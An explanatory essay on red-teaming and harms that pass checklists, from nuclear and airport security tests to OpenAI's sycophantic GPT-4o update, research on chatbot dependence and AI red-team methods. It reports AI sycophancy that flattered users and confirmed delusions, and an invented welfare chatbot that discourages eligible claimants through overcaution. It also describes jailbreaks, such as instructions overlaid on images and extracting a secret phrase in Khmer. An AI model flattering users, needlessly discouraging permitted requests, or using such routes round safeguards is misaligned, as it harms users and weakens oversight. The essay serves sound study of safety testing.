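There were also many plain failures to follow the rules. NRC inspectors found a guard who had been asleep for more than half an hour, and an officer who had falsified a log to show that he had checked doors when he was somewhere else. At another plant, two detectors found metal in several people's clothing, but the guards let them in without a search. The NRC still rated the plant with the sleeping guard and the plant that skipped the searches as meeting security objectives. In 2000 and 2001 it recorded 72 security violations in a category that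 required no written response from the plant, and none in any more serious category. The NRC told GAO that these were "relatively minor issues". GAO disagreed, and a sleeping guard seems serious when the security plan depends on guards.

Some plants may have lost their mock battles because the guards performed badly, not because the plan asked for too little. In seven of the 80 reports, the guards didn't understand or properly apply the NRC's guidance on deadly force. But the table suggests that the plans also asked for too little. Plants that went beyond their plans lost less than half as often as plants that didn't, and going beyond the plans should have made less difference if they had already been sufficient. This comparison is observational, so the difference may have other causes. GAO counted extra training as a stronger defence, and that training may have only corrected poor performance.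 The plants that prepared hardest may also have been better run to begin with.

### An attack that nobody rehearsed

In spring 2002, after hijackers had flown airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001, Meserve told Congress that no existing nuclear facility had been specifically designed to withstand a deliberate high-speed impact by a large airliner, because nobody had thought it a credible threat. Lyman notes that, according to the 9/11 Commission, the plotters had considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York.

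Ten years of mock attacks hadn't uncovered this possibility. The attackers took their threat model from the same document that the plants used to write their plans, so they could discover that a plant would lose to a gang on foot, but not that the gang might arrive by air. An airliner was an unlisted harm for both sides. The mock attackers had been looking for new ways to carry out a listed attack, which is useful but much narrower than looking for whatever the list leaves out. (It might not have helped much if they had thought of it, since guards with rifles can't stop a Boeing 767.)

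The NRC suspended the programme after the attacks, and in 2005 Congress required mock attacks at least once every three years. The mock attacks became more realistic. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command now help design them, and electronic equipment simulates gunfire. Some artificial features remained, and GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, a later review, recommended that the NRC look for ways to reduce them. Power Magazine reports that the agency notifies plants in advance, partly for safety reasons.

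The guards now win nearly every time. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, rates 30 of 33 exercises as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. No year since 2018 had more than two ineffective exercises. Even Lyman agrees that security has improved significantly since the 1990s. Repeated tests against better attackers coincided with fewer defeats, which is encouraging for red-teaming. But the plants also had to meet a tougher design basis threat and hire more guards during those years, so the improvement can't be credited to the tests alone. The standard for success has also changed. An exercise now counts as effective if the plant carries out its protective strategy in line with its approved plans and the NRC's other requirements, so the result partly measures compliance.

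The NRC plans to stop running the attacks after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead watch one exercise that each plant conducts itself.

### Airport checkpoints

Meserve thought that better airport and airline security was the best general defence against an attack by airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated airport security before 2001, had set up a red team after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 to try to get mock weapons and bombs past the screeners. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, said after the September 11 attacks that it had succeeded up to 90% of the time. This is weak evidence about the average airport, because "up to" describes the team's best results and Dzakovic was in a dispute with the agency, which he accused of ignoring the team's findings.

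The agency's routine tests provide more useful evidence. Congress's auditors reported in 2000 that screeners had missed 20% of the dangerous objects in 1987 tests, and that they did significantly worse as later tests came closer to what a terrorist might do. Scores on standard test objects were therefore a poor guide to how screeners would do against someone trying to fool them.

The red team had mostly shown that screeners broke the rules by missing forbidden objects, such as guns in bags. The hijackers of September 2001 also benefited from what the rules permitted. They seem to have relied mainly on short knives, and the airlines' checkpoint guide allowed blades under four inches, so a screener who followed it perfectly would have handed such a knife back to its owner.

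The government then took over most of the screening, and in 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tested it again. ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. That figure is hard to check because the full results are classified. But the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the results were consistent across the eight airports tested, which varied in size and included some with private screeners. He also said that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, which answers the complaint that only an expert could have got through.

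Roth attributed the failures to the technology, the procedures and human error. Human error means a screener didn't follow the checklist, while a faulty procedure is a gap in the checklist itself, so a screener can follow it correctly and still miss the bomb. Without the classified report, outsiders can't tell how many of the 67 failures came from each. The total is therefore strong evidence about whether the checkpoints worked, but provides very little evidence about whether their rules were good enough.

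### Computer networks

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, runs red-team assessments of critical infrastructure operators and publishes accounts of a few of them without naming the target. The red team tries to get into the network, spread through it, and reach the organisation's most important systems, ideally without anyone noticing.

In February 2023, CISA published an advisory about a red-team test of a large organisation with several sites. The organisation had asked for the test, and CISA credited it with a "mature cyber posture". The team got in and moved between sites undetected, even when it deliberately tried to set off an alarm. But a request for a second proof of identity, a standard item on any security checklist, kept the team out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time on another.

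A second advisory, from November 2024, describes another organisation that had volunteered. The red team got in through a hidden access point that an outside company had left behind after an earlier security test, then took control of the organisation's main network and several sensitive systems. Leaving the access point in place went against accepted practice, because security testers are supposed to clean up after themselves, though few organisations think to check that they have. CISA also found that the organisation relied too heavily on software that monitors individual computers and had too little protection on the network between them. This second weakness is closer to a gap, at least in the organisation's own idea of what it needed.

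In July 2024, CISA published an account of a red-team test at a federal agency that had no advance notice. The team got in through a known flaw that the agency hadn't yet patched, although prompt patching is a standard checklist item. It stayed for months before anyone at the agency found it.

These cases are weaker evidence than the nuclear tests. The two infrastructure organisations volunteered, perhaps because they were confident or worried, and CISA chose which cases to publish for their lessons, so the three cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The advisories also don't establish that the targets had met a particular set of rules, since a "mature" organisation can still be out of compliance with many of them. The clearest lesson is that an organisation with a good security programme can have an intruder for weeks or months without knowing. Most of the individual weaknesses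 were ones CISA already tells everyone to fix.

Similarly, in research on AI systems, defences that did well on fixed tests have often failed against testers who adapted to them.

### Banks that must be attacked

Financial regulators have made such tests part of supervision. The Bank of England launched its CBEST scheme in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Specialists first study which criminals or hostile states are likely to attack a particular bank, and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems, and only a few employees know it's a test. Since January 2025, an EU regulation has required financial institutions selected by regulators to undergo such tests at least every three years.

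Regulators generally choose institutions because their failure would hurt the wider financial system, not because they look weak, so selection bias is less of a problem here than with CISA's volunteers. The industry is also heavily regulated, and a bank that couldn't document many completed security checks would already be in trouble. Individual results are confidential, and TIBER-EU deliberately has no pass or fail, so there is no table of results like the nuclear one.

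The Bank of England publishes summaries of what its testers find, and these repeatedly list basic problems that banks have known about for decades, such as weak passwords, excessive access rights and poor monitoring. If that is typical, much of what a bank learns from an expensive simulated attack is that it isn't following its own policies. An unannounced audit could find many of the same weaknesses more cheaply, although it wouldn't show how an attacker could combine three small ones to reach the payment system.

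## AI harms that pass the usual checks

Testers who break into banks and government networks mostly find that somebody has ignored a rule. But OpenAI seems to have followed its own release process when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update did well on nearly every check, but it made the chatbot *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them far too much. Four days after the release began, OpenAI was withdrawing it.

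OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published a week later, is the fullest account of the release process. It is detailed and unflattering, but it deserves some suspicion because OpenAI is describing its own mistake. Reporters have since added to the account and contradicted it on one point.

### What OpenAI checked

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. It gives the model a prompt, rates the responses using several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

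OpenAI often tests such changes separately, then combines them into one model and checks that model in four ways:

- *Offline evaluations* are fixed sets of test questions, on subjects such as maths and coding but also on personality and general usefulness.
- In hands-on testing, experienced staff talk with the model to judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. They call this a "vibe check".
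- *Safety evaluations* mostly look for direct harm by a malicious user. They also cover the model's answers to high-stakes questions, for example about suicide or health.
- In an *A/B test*, a small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and it doesn't mention any for this update. Even so, AI researcher Lambert (2025) estimates in the newsletter article *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the usual checks add up to hundreds of separate signals.

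The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But none of the evaluations used to approve the launch tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that this wasn't enough reason to hold back an update with good scores, and released it on 24 and 25 April. The company now says that "this was the wrong call".

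Users complained at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that somebody asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

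That earlier version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back any further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to try new versions first on volunteers willing to give feedback. It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

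### What the testers noticed

Before the launch, the warning came from testers who had no score to support it. OpenAI had asked these testers, who were not a red team, whether the model behaved as it should, and some were mainly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody seems to have told them to search for harm. A formal red team might not have done any better. If it had assumed a malicious user, as most of the safety evaluations did, it would have overlooked the ordinary user who wanted advice.

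The testers' instructions therefore matter more than their title. These testers were free to notice anything, as a good red team is, but nobody was assigned to turn an impression into an example. A tester who had set out to learn how the model responds to a user's bad idea could have asked the one-sentence question about the cereal cafe in a minute, then tried the same thing with a user who wants to stop taking their medication. A transcript of a bad answer would have been much harder to dismiss than a tester's impression.

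The warning may have been more specific than OpenAI admits. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overruled people who had correctly identified the harm.

Lambert gives a plausible reason why the scores outweighed intuition. Researchers and engineers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and when they have hundreds of measurements, they can easily assume that nothing important is missing.

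### Approved changes that combine badly

Sycophancy is one of several AI harms that have looked acceptable when somebody checked. Such a harm may come from combining approved parts, improve the score on the chosen measure, or develop only over weeks of use. It may affect people who weren't in the test, or appear only in the finished product. People may also disagree about whether it is a harm. These categories overlap, and sycophancy fits most of them.

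Each of the April changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, warns in an article that a benign language model can likewise become hazardous when someone connects it to a web browser or a payment system.

The usual advice is to test the whole product as well as its parts, and OpenAI did. The combined model passed all four kinds of check because none of the scores measured what had gone wrong with it. Testing the whole product helps only if testers look in the right place, or search without deciding in advance where the problem will be.

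It's also unclear how much the combination mattered. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler one, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If that is right, a single change caused most of the harm.

### Harms that users reward

If users like flattery, an A/B test will record more flattery as an improvement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people prefer flattery and how it affects them.

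The researchers first measured how sycophantic 11 widely used models were. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 2,000 posts in which the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer the opposite in 51% of cases. The voters had reached a clear verdict on these posts, though a forum vote isn't a perfect standard of right and wrong.

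In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

The study measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a friend. But it does show why the April A/B test was so misleading. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users preferred the harmful version. Lambert quotes another researcher, John Schulman, as suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just described a quarrel with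 his sister is badly placed to judge the advice he gets about it.

### Harms that take weeks

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the immediate output of an AI system from its "second-order" effects, the longer-term consequences of using it. Benchmarks measure the output, usually one question and answer at a time. Such a test can't detect a harm that builds up over a month, however carefully the questions are written.

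OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, then, after many messages, give an answer it should have withheld. OpenAI published this in August, the same month it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT.

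The user can change as well, and a red team came across an early sign of this by accident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI gave outside red teamers early access to a humanlike voice feature in 2024, the testers thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then ran with 981 people. The participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average. Those who used it most ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led them to chat more, instead of the reverse.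 The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved. A *steering vector* is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to make a trait stronger or weaker. The team used one to produce five versions of a chatbot, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

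At the first session, people rated the versions that sought a relationship about 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap was about 4 points. But people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as the appeal wore off. They reported more sadness when the conversations ended and were keener to have an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of dependence. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect, good or bad, on mental health or social life.

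I wouldn't call this proof of addiction, and the researchers don't either. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and missing a daily companion is fairly normal. The more important finding for testing is that first impressions overestimated how much people would like the friendlier versions later, so a one-conversation test measures such a chatbot when people find it most appealing.

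Another trial suggests, by contrast, that companion chatbots may be no more addictive than other things people do on their phones, at least for the average person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a design in which some people use a companion chatbot and others play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, with a follow-up four weeks later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of this kind with 183 people, in which the word games were more habit-forming.

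### People who were not in the test

Studying the average user may miss harms that affect a small share of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that for a service with more than 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

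OpenAI hasn't published how many users were in its A/B test. If it had picked 1,000 at random, there would have been about an even chance that none of them showed signs of psychosis or mania that week. If one did, that user's ratings would have barely changed the average. The user might also have pressed thumbs-up, since a chatbot that confirms a delusion can be pleasant to talk to.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have had a crisis while using it whatever it told them, so we can't tell from these cases how often it was the cause. But the conversations are alarming. ChatGPT told one man that he was living in a computer simulation, and another that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

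Age was another gap. OpenAI says it used to specify one ideal behaviour for all its users and only later added protections for those it knows are under 18.

Social media companies made a similar mistake earlier. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, write that platforms relying on their own staff to judge harmful content often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and sexual minorities. The staff weren't necessarily careless. Some harms don't occur to a group of engineers in California because the engineers have never experienced them.

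### Harms outside the model

Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, a former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of Replika users who reported intense loss when a company policy or a technical change changed or ended the relationship.

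No test of the language model could have found this harm, because it came from a price change rather than a fault in the model. Scale AI recommends separating the model from the product that a company builds on it, and both from the wider system, which includes the users and their circumstances. A tester who looks only at the model's answers will miss how a subscription fee can harm a lonely person. The forum posts don't show how many people were affected, but they do show that a tester would have had to look at the product's pricing and its users' circumstances.

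Personalization also makes testing harder. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Lambert points out that to test for this, the company would have to invent users with realistic histories, and it could never cover them all.

### Harms people disagree about

Feffer and colleagues divide risks into "consentive" ones, where people agree on the definition and the danger, and contested ones. Consentive risks include leaking private information and writing vulnerable code. Hate speech is contested because it has many definitions, and instructions for building a bomb are contested because some people would accept them in some contexts. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with contested risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They think this is the wrong balance, partly because efforts to suppress contested content have produced models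 that refuse harmless questions, such as how to buy a can of Coke.

Their distinction is less clear than it looks, as they partly concede by calling it a spectrum. They count material for phishing emails as unacceptable in any situation, but companies send fake phishing emails to train their own staff. Also, a harm isn't minor just because people disagree about it.

Gillespie and colleagues argue that deciding what counts as harm always requires a value judgement. AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but they rarely explain how they decide what is harmful or whether their staff are the right people to decide. Red teams started work before anyone had settled which harms to look for, so they drew up their own lists. When the public has no part in this, the designers' values become the standard by default. The essay, by researchers at Microsoft, draws on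 observation and the history of social media, and it doesn't measure how often companies misjudge what is harmful. But its basic argument seems right to me, because a red team that reports a harm is claiming both that something happened and that it was bad, and more testing can only check the first claim.

Emotional reliance on chatbots shows how the two get mixed up. Some of the disagreement is about facts:

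- *Irresponsible Counselors* reports that earlier researchers identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use.
- *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' accounts of their own behaviour don't fit some current ideas of AI dependence, especially those based on time spent.
- *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that emotional dependence often occurred alongside harm in people's relationships with AI companions. One participant felt sad to be confiding in an AI for want of anyone else, which could be a harm of the chatbot or the reason for using it.

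Better studies could settle much of this, but not whether someone who depends on an AI and is satisfied with it is worse off, or who should decide that. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020 over Replika, when some thought the app was too risky and others replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The question came up again in 2025, after the company released GPT-5, a less flattering model. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI began to let people choose a friendlier personality.

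Experts also disagree about which responses are desirable. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 responses in serious mental health situations, and they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

### Whether anyone could have known

The risk of sycophancy was known in advance, which counts against the objection that all these cases are obvious only in hindsight. A researcher described the risk in 2021, OpenAI's rival Anthropic built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec warned against it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, she had tested the company's technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about eating disorders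 and suicidal thoughts.

The objection has some force against the decision to launch. Lambert notes that strange-feeling models are common and that it's hard to tell what is wrong with them. Nobody has counted how often testers felt uneasy about an update that then did no harm. If testers feel uneasy about every release, "slightly off" was weak evidence. And people who warned about companion apps in 2020 weren't predicting what one update would do five years later.

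Companies can also be slow to act on risks they already know about. After the trial with MIT, OpenAI's safety researchers had the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't pursue the idea until months later, when it was clear how badly some users had been affected.

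Harms that red teams found during testing are better evidence against the hindsight objection. In all six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Those exercises may not be typical, since companies have little reason to publicise one that found nothing.

### Adding the harm to the list

If the harms were foreseeable, a better checklist might have been enough. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy in May 2025, and in October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. The additions appear to have helped, since clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance.

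But the new item may test the wrong thing. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier research treated sycophancy as agreement with a stated claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France". A model can pass that test and still flatter people. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a model that assures her she didn't is disagreeing with her claim while telling her what she wants to hear. A company that added the older kind of test in 2024 could have passed it and still released much the same model.

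Gaps also remained in areas close to the new items. A Stanford psychiatrist who helped evaluate GPT-5 praised its advice but said the model couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI calls it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risks that only become clear over time.

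Some items would also be slow to check. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. A four-week trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues would take up a large part of each interval, and the company would have to repeat it whenever it changed the model's personality.

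## How a red team looks for harms nobody has listed

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, but nobody had the job of finding out what was wrong. A red team does have that job. Three organisations have described how they think a team should go about it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain how OpenAI works with outside testers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is a discussion paper from Britain's online-safety regulator, and warns that it is "not formal guidance". Combined, their advice comes to roughly eight steps:

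1. Decide what to test: the model, the product or the whole service.
2. Name who could be hurt, and work backwards to how.
3. Write down the assumptions that make the system look safe.
4. Explore freely before testing set goals.
5. Record every attempt, including the failures.
6. Rate how severe each finding is.
7. Repeat the finding.
8. Turn it into a standing test.

### A chatbot that avoids wrong advice

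Suppose a city council launches a chatbot that tells residents which welfare benefits they can claim. (The chatbot, its users and all the figures about it are invented.) Before the launch, council staff confirm that the chatbot:

1. states the benefit rules correctly
2. doesn't tell people to claim if they don't qualify
3. links to the official rules
4. makes clear that it is a computer program
5. keeps personal details private
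6. refuses to help with fraud
7. doesn't insult anyone
8. gives the same answers to people of different ethnic groups
9. works with screen readers
10. passes anyone who mentions suicide to a human.

The developer worked hardest on the second item, because people who receive a benefit by mistake may have to pay it back. The chatbot became discouraging because, in training, an answer lost points if it encouraged someone who didn't qualify but lost nothing if it discouraged someone who did.

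Maria, a care worker whose hours change every week, asks a chatbot whether she can get help with her rent. It replies that her income may be too high in some months, that the rules are complicated, and that she should apply only if she is confident she meets the conditions. Both statements are true, and the advice sounds prudent. Maria qualifies, but she isn't confident that she does, so she doesn't apply.

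### From the target to the assumption

The council could test the language model alone, the chatbot built on it, or the whole service, including what residents do after they close the chat. Maria's loss happens in the whole service. Microsoft's team tested an AI system that processed videos and found that an outdated video component would let an attacker use a malicious file to reach internal resources. Testers who looked only at the AI model would have missed this.

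The team also has to choose which version of the model to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing a model without safeguards reveals the underlying risks early, but the results may be out of date by launch. Testing the released version reveals exactly what users get, but by then people are already using it. In the council's case, testing only an early version would be misleading, since that version might have told Maria to apply.

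For the second step, Ahmad and colleagues suggest the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with possible harms and working back to how they could happen, because a team that starts with its favourite attacks is less likely to find something that matters in the real world. The team can narrow the search by considering what the system can do, since there is little point in hiding instructions in a code that a small model can't read. Where people use the system matters too, because the same model is more dangerous summarising patients' records than helping someone write a story.

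Ofcom suggests inventing characters. In its hypothetical exercise on a social media chatbot, one child comes across eating-disorder content while asking about food and exercise, and another is already ill and goes looking for it. The council's team might invent a fraudster, a resident who has to repay money, and a resident who qualifies but never claims. The team could easily leave out the third, because people like Maria don't know they have lost anything, so they don't complain.

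The published methods leave the third step mostly implicit. A CSET post on choosing red-teaming tools comes closest to spelling it out, with the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, or staff files if it is worried about a smooth talker. If it prepares for the wrong threat, the vault may stay locked and the bank may feel safe for no good reason.

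The council's team should therefore finish the sentence "this is safe because..." in as many ways as it can. It might write that residents will make good decisions if the facts are right, that anyone who is unsure will ask somebody else, and that a cautious answer does no harm.

The last assumption is false. The second step listed people like Maria as possible victims, but a tester who believed that caution was harmless could still have read her whole conversation and marked it as a pass. Writing the assumption down exposes the problem and makes the test fairly obvious. The team asks questions on behalf of people who qualify and counts how many of them the chatbot discourages.

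This step can easily fail because it depends on someone noticing what everybody else takes for granted. An outsider is more likely to notice it, especially one who has spent years persuading people to claim.

### From an impression to a test

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish open-ended exploration, in which testers try whatever they like, from structured testing of chosen subjects. Testers exploring GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Microsoft's team tried several approaches on a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the team overlaid the instructions on a picture.

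A team looking for harms that nobody has listed should explore before it picks a target. Ofcom first advises teams to define clearly the harm they are looking for, with examples of what counts. That suits a targeted test, but a team that starts this way will have trouble finding a harm that nobody has defined. The council could give an experienced benefits adviser two days with the chatbot and no targets. If she asks it about her last ten clients' cases, she may notice that it discourages applying in five of the eight cases where she told the client to apply.

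OpenAI asks testers to record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, how risky it seems, and how they decided. Failed attacks belong in the record too, because nobody can calculate a success rate without them. ActiveFence, a company that tests language models, scores a model differently depending on whether it refuses a dangerous request, doesn't recognise it, or replies with nonsense. None of these responses is harmful today, but a more capable model might understand the request.

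Severity is harder to record because it needs judgement. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it. An expert told Ofcom that companies are less likely to fix a problem that takes more than about 20 exchanges to produce, since ordinary users rarely go that far. This seems a poor rule for chatbots that people confide in, because some ChatGPT users talked to it for a long time before they got into trouble. Anyone looking for offensive language would give Maria's conversation a low severity rating, but she is an ordinary user who lost help with her rent after one question.

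A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer may be a fluke. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts that mentioned people, such as a secretary and a boss, without giving their sex. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

The council's team could invent 40 households that the adviser confirms are eligible, and ask the chatbot about each one 25 times. Suppose the chatbot discourages the household in 430 of the 1,000 conversations, while an earlier version, from before the developer penalised wrong encouragement, does so in 120. These results would support the adviser's impression and make the training the likely cause. The team still wouldn't know how many real people gave up, and would have to ask some of them to find out.

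The final step is to keep the problem from returning. After a red-teaming exercise, OpenAI checks whether its existing policies cover each example. If they don't, it has to decide whether to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it then took some of the testers' prompts, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used another program to check that the system refused or safely rewrote the requests.

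The council can likewise add an eleventh item, that the chatbot encourages at least nine in ten eligible households to apply. It also has to keep the second item, or the developer could pass by making the chatbot encourage everybody. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can create a new risk. The council's problem arose in this way, because preventing wrong advice also discouraged people from applying.

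### What experts find

Experts are best at finding harms that take specialist knowledge to recognise. ActiveFence's specialists in areas such as child safety and suicide wrote more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. To test for hate speech in Bengali, they used phrases that Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists direct at Hindus, which few engineers in California would know. Microsoft's team found that an AI judge could recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but the team needed human specialists to assess content about medicine and cybersecurity.

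But experts mostly look for problems in their own field. Gillespie and colleagues note that the 50 or more outsiders who tested GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the part of the industry that polices online content. A security expert would probably check whether the council's chatbot leaks personal details, but not whether it puts people off. The most useful expert for Maria might be another claimant. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) presents public participation as a way to focus the work on a community's own concerns.

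The language a tester speaks can matter as much as her profession. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, compares attempts to get a secret phrase out of a model. In English, this took 58 techniques and more than an hour. In Khmer, the tester asked whether the model knew any special words and got the phrase at once. This is a single example, and Microsoft found that English-only safety training on one of its models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three are much more common online than Khmer, which may explain the difference.

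### Where crowds go

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) provides the best early evidence on whether a crowd of red-teamers will cover every kind of harm. Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk with its models and "make the AI behave badly". The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for one group after another. Most workers were paid for each set of five conversations, so a template let them earn money faster. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, though the models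 had learned from code and could write code. Anthropic's own staff found that a model would say offensive things if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the dataset had no attacks of that kind either.

Paying workers by the conversation and asking for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" seems to have drawn them towards insults and away from anything that took time or expertise. Those instructions were unlikely to make someone think of a polite chatbot that discourages people from claiming benefits. However, Ganguli and colleagues didn't measure whether workers chose topics because they were easy, and some topics may have been popular because they are common risks.

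The crowd found some harms that weren't on a list. When reviewers sorted the sample into 20 topics, they often had to choose "other". The researchers also found small groups of attacks that involved cruelty to animals or subtle attempts to draw out misinformation. But the reviewers and the original testers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

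The 2023 DEF CON contest set narrower goals. Participants could choose from 21 challenges based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days.

| Challenge | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 |
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 |
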